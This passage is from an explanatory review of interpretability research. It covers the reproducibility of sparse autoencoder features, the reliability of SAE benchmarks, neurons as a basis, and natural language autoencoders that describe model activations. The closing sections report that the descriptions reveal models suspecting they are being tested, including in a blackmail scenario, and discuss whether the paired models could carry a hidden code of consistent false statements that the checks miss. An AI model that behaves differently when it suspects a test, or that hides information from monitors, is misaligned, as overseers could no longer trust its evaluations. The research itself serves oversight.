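Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it fired with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in another SAE fired on word fragments, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses real patterns that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to break up an activation rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

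Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 runs to estimate how often each feature reappears. Their SAEs had 16,384 features and described the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary. The type of SAE also mattered:

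| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, penalty on total weight | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The most reproducible SAE may not be the most accurate, given the results on artificial data. TopK features recur more often when fewer are active, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix features together in that same setting. The pressure to mix correlated features is present in every run, so separate runs may well learn similar mixtures. The matching rule is also lenient. In the two-feature example, the mixture (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.8 with g, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would count it as a match for the correct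 feature.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, punctuation or capital letters. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features.

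Removing unstable features also did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's loss than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Random sampling may explain the apparent conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important features are often unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features, and the average damage could hide a few features whose removal does a lot of harm.

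To test whether the unstable features of different runs have anything in common, they then trained a linear classifier to predict from a feature's direction whether it is unstable. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable, and it did almost as well on features from another run. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same part of the space in every run, even though their individual directions differ.

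The claim that this region is a low-dimensional subspace has weaker support. The unstable features had a lower effective rank than the stable ones (59–65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80%), but that is still more than 450 dimensions. There were also about five times as many stable features, and a smaller set of directions tends to have a lower effective rank even if both sets are random. Comparing the unstable features with a random sample of the same number of stable ones would control for this difference in set size.

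An artificial example shows how a subspace can be reproducible when its features are not. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in a single plane. Across runs, SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Directions crowded into a plane have many near-substitutes, so each run can divide the plane differently. The same would apply to features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week. They say this mechanism is enough to produce unstable features, but they don't claim it explains all the unstable features in real models.

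Combining runs can make a dictionary more reproducible. A new SAE built from the features that recurred most often across runs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one after brief training. Finding those features requires training other SAEs first, but a modest number was enough. Further training made some of the new SAE's features less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help a little with reconstruction.

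### When to stop training

Reconstruction can stop improving long before separate training runs learn similar features. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu (2026) trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. To compare two runs, Liu took each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other run and averaged the results. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), when the two dictionaries were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and ended at 0.73.

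Random dictionaries scored about 0.30, so 0.73 is 2.4 times that baseline. In Pythia-410M, well-trained SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline. This doesn't mean they were more reproducible, since random vectors in a wider space have lower cosines, which allows higher ratios. In the arithmetic model, even identical dictionaries would reach only 3.3.

Training procedures can also produce temporary agreement. SAEs often contain dead features, which never fire, and a common remedy is to reset them. Resetting them raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below the level of SAEs trained without resets, so a single early measurement would have been misleading.

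Longer training does not remove instability altogether. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

### Benchmarks for SAEs

SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs, is a possible alternative if reconstruction and automatic descriptions are poor guides. Chanin checked whether its measures do three things a good measure should: give nearly the same score when repeated on the same SAE with a new random seed, give higher scores to artificial SAEs that are closer to a known answer, and distinguish between SAEs at different stages of training.

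Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal each failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue. The other measures were noisier than researchers generally assume. The most reliable was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing, but even it separated variants of one SAE design poorly. Small differences on SAEBench are therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better than another, unless the researchers repeated the evaluation and reported the spread of scores.

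### Neurons as coordinates

One response to all this is to stop training dictionaries and use units the model already has. The output of an MLP with m hidden units, or neurons, is

MLP(h) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_m w_m

leaving aside any constant offset. Here aᵢ is the value neuron i computes for the current token, and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The sum is exact, so there is no leftover. There is also no sparsity setting to get wrong and no second training run whose seed could change the answer. J-lens vectors also come from the model itself, but they depend on an average over texts.

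In Gemma 4 31B, the exact sum has 21,504 terms at every layer. A short description has to drop most of them, and what the dropped neurons contributed becomes a new leftover. The sum leaves out what attention writes to the stream. It also requires the neurons' values from the actual run, because many combinations of neurons could produce the same activation.

Several recent studies are more favourable to neurons, which had a poor reputation because many of them fire on unrelated inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations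 in those MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Splicing in an SAE reconstruction at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss by 3.3%, but the comparison is rough because the models differ and zeroing activations leaves the rest of the stream in place.

Other models need a much larger share of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Qwen model also has an MLP that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

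A sum of 286,000 terms is too long to read. Explaining one answer may take many fewer terms, since most of those neurons could matter for other aspects of the prediction. The count is still a useful correction to the idea that larger models are simpler in this sense.

### What a neuron means

Whether a neuron has one meaning depends on how broadly one defines a meaning. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 90% had one main role and 7% had two related ones. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on the *Titanic* also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which one could call a single theme or several.

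Tigges and colleagues used more objective tests. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a description of it. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but the alternatives were random passages, which are easy to rule out. Passages on similar topics that don't activate the neuron would be a harder test.

In another test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This is better evidence than the judge's accuracy because it measures how much of the neuron's effect the description captures. The test provides less evidence about weak activations, which are much more common.

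*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the stream, which an automatic description of its inputs failed to mention. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

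Reading the neurons' outputs with the J-lens could miss contributions that no single word describes. Facts also remained spread across neurons, since making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so an analyst could interpret each one but would still have to work out how they combine.

The results in their second article are encouraging for practical work. Neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Neither use requires a neuron to be the smallest unit of the model's computation.

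### Descriptions instead of directions

Another approach represents activations with ordinary text instead of fixed directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to describe an activation in text and rebuild it from the description. The first model receives the activation in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model when the squared error of the estimate is small, and ordinary training improves the second.

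Both start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone. This initial training was enough to explain about 30–40% of the variance, and the full training raised the figure to 60–80%. So perhaps half of the final score comes from the kind of information one could get by reading the text. The remaining FVU of 0.2–0.4 is somewhat worse than that of many SAEs, although the comparison is rough because the layers and the scaling of activations differ.

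Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on questions with known answers, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. Accuracy on five such tests improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test. This autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score than those for the two Haiku models but did better on four of the five tests, so reconstruction scores are a poor way to compare descriptions across models.

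Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse. They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the stream. When the steering was strong enough, the model used "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though this worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on the rhyme.

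The rabbit experiment might have worked merely by promoting the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common and had a larger effect than a random push.

### Fluent false statements

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. During training, reconstruction improved but the rate of false statements stayed about the same.

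This would be expected from the training objective, which rewards descriptions the reader can decode, whether or not they are true. If the writer always names the same wrong king when the text is about a certain dynasty, the reader can learn that the name indicates that dynasty. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false statements on a related subject also helped.

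Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a hidden code. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the information is not mainly in the exact wording. But these changes preserve false statements, so the check can't detect a code made of consistent errors. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

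A claim that the model privately suspects a test is much harder to verify than a statement about the text. The researchers therefore varied how much a situation looked like a test and whether they steered the model towards thinking it was one. The frequency with which the descriptions mentioned testing rose and fell as predicted. The descriptions flagged suspicion of a test in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven evaluations in which the model never mentioned a test.

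In a blackmail scenario, however, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model's own written reasoning, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions taken next to sentences in which the model said it suspected a test did not mention that suspicion. As with an empty J-lens readout, a description that leaves out a suspicion is weak evidence that the model has none.
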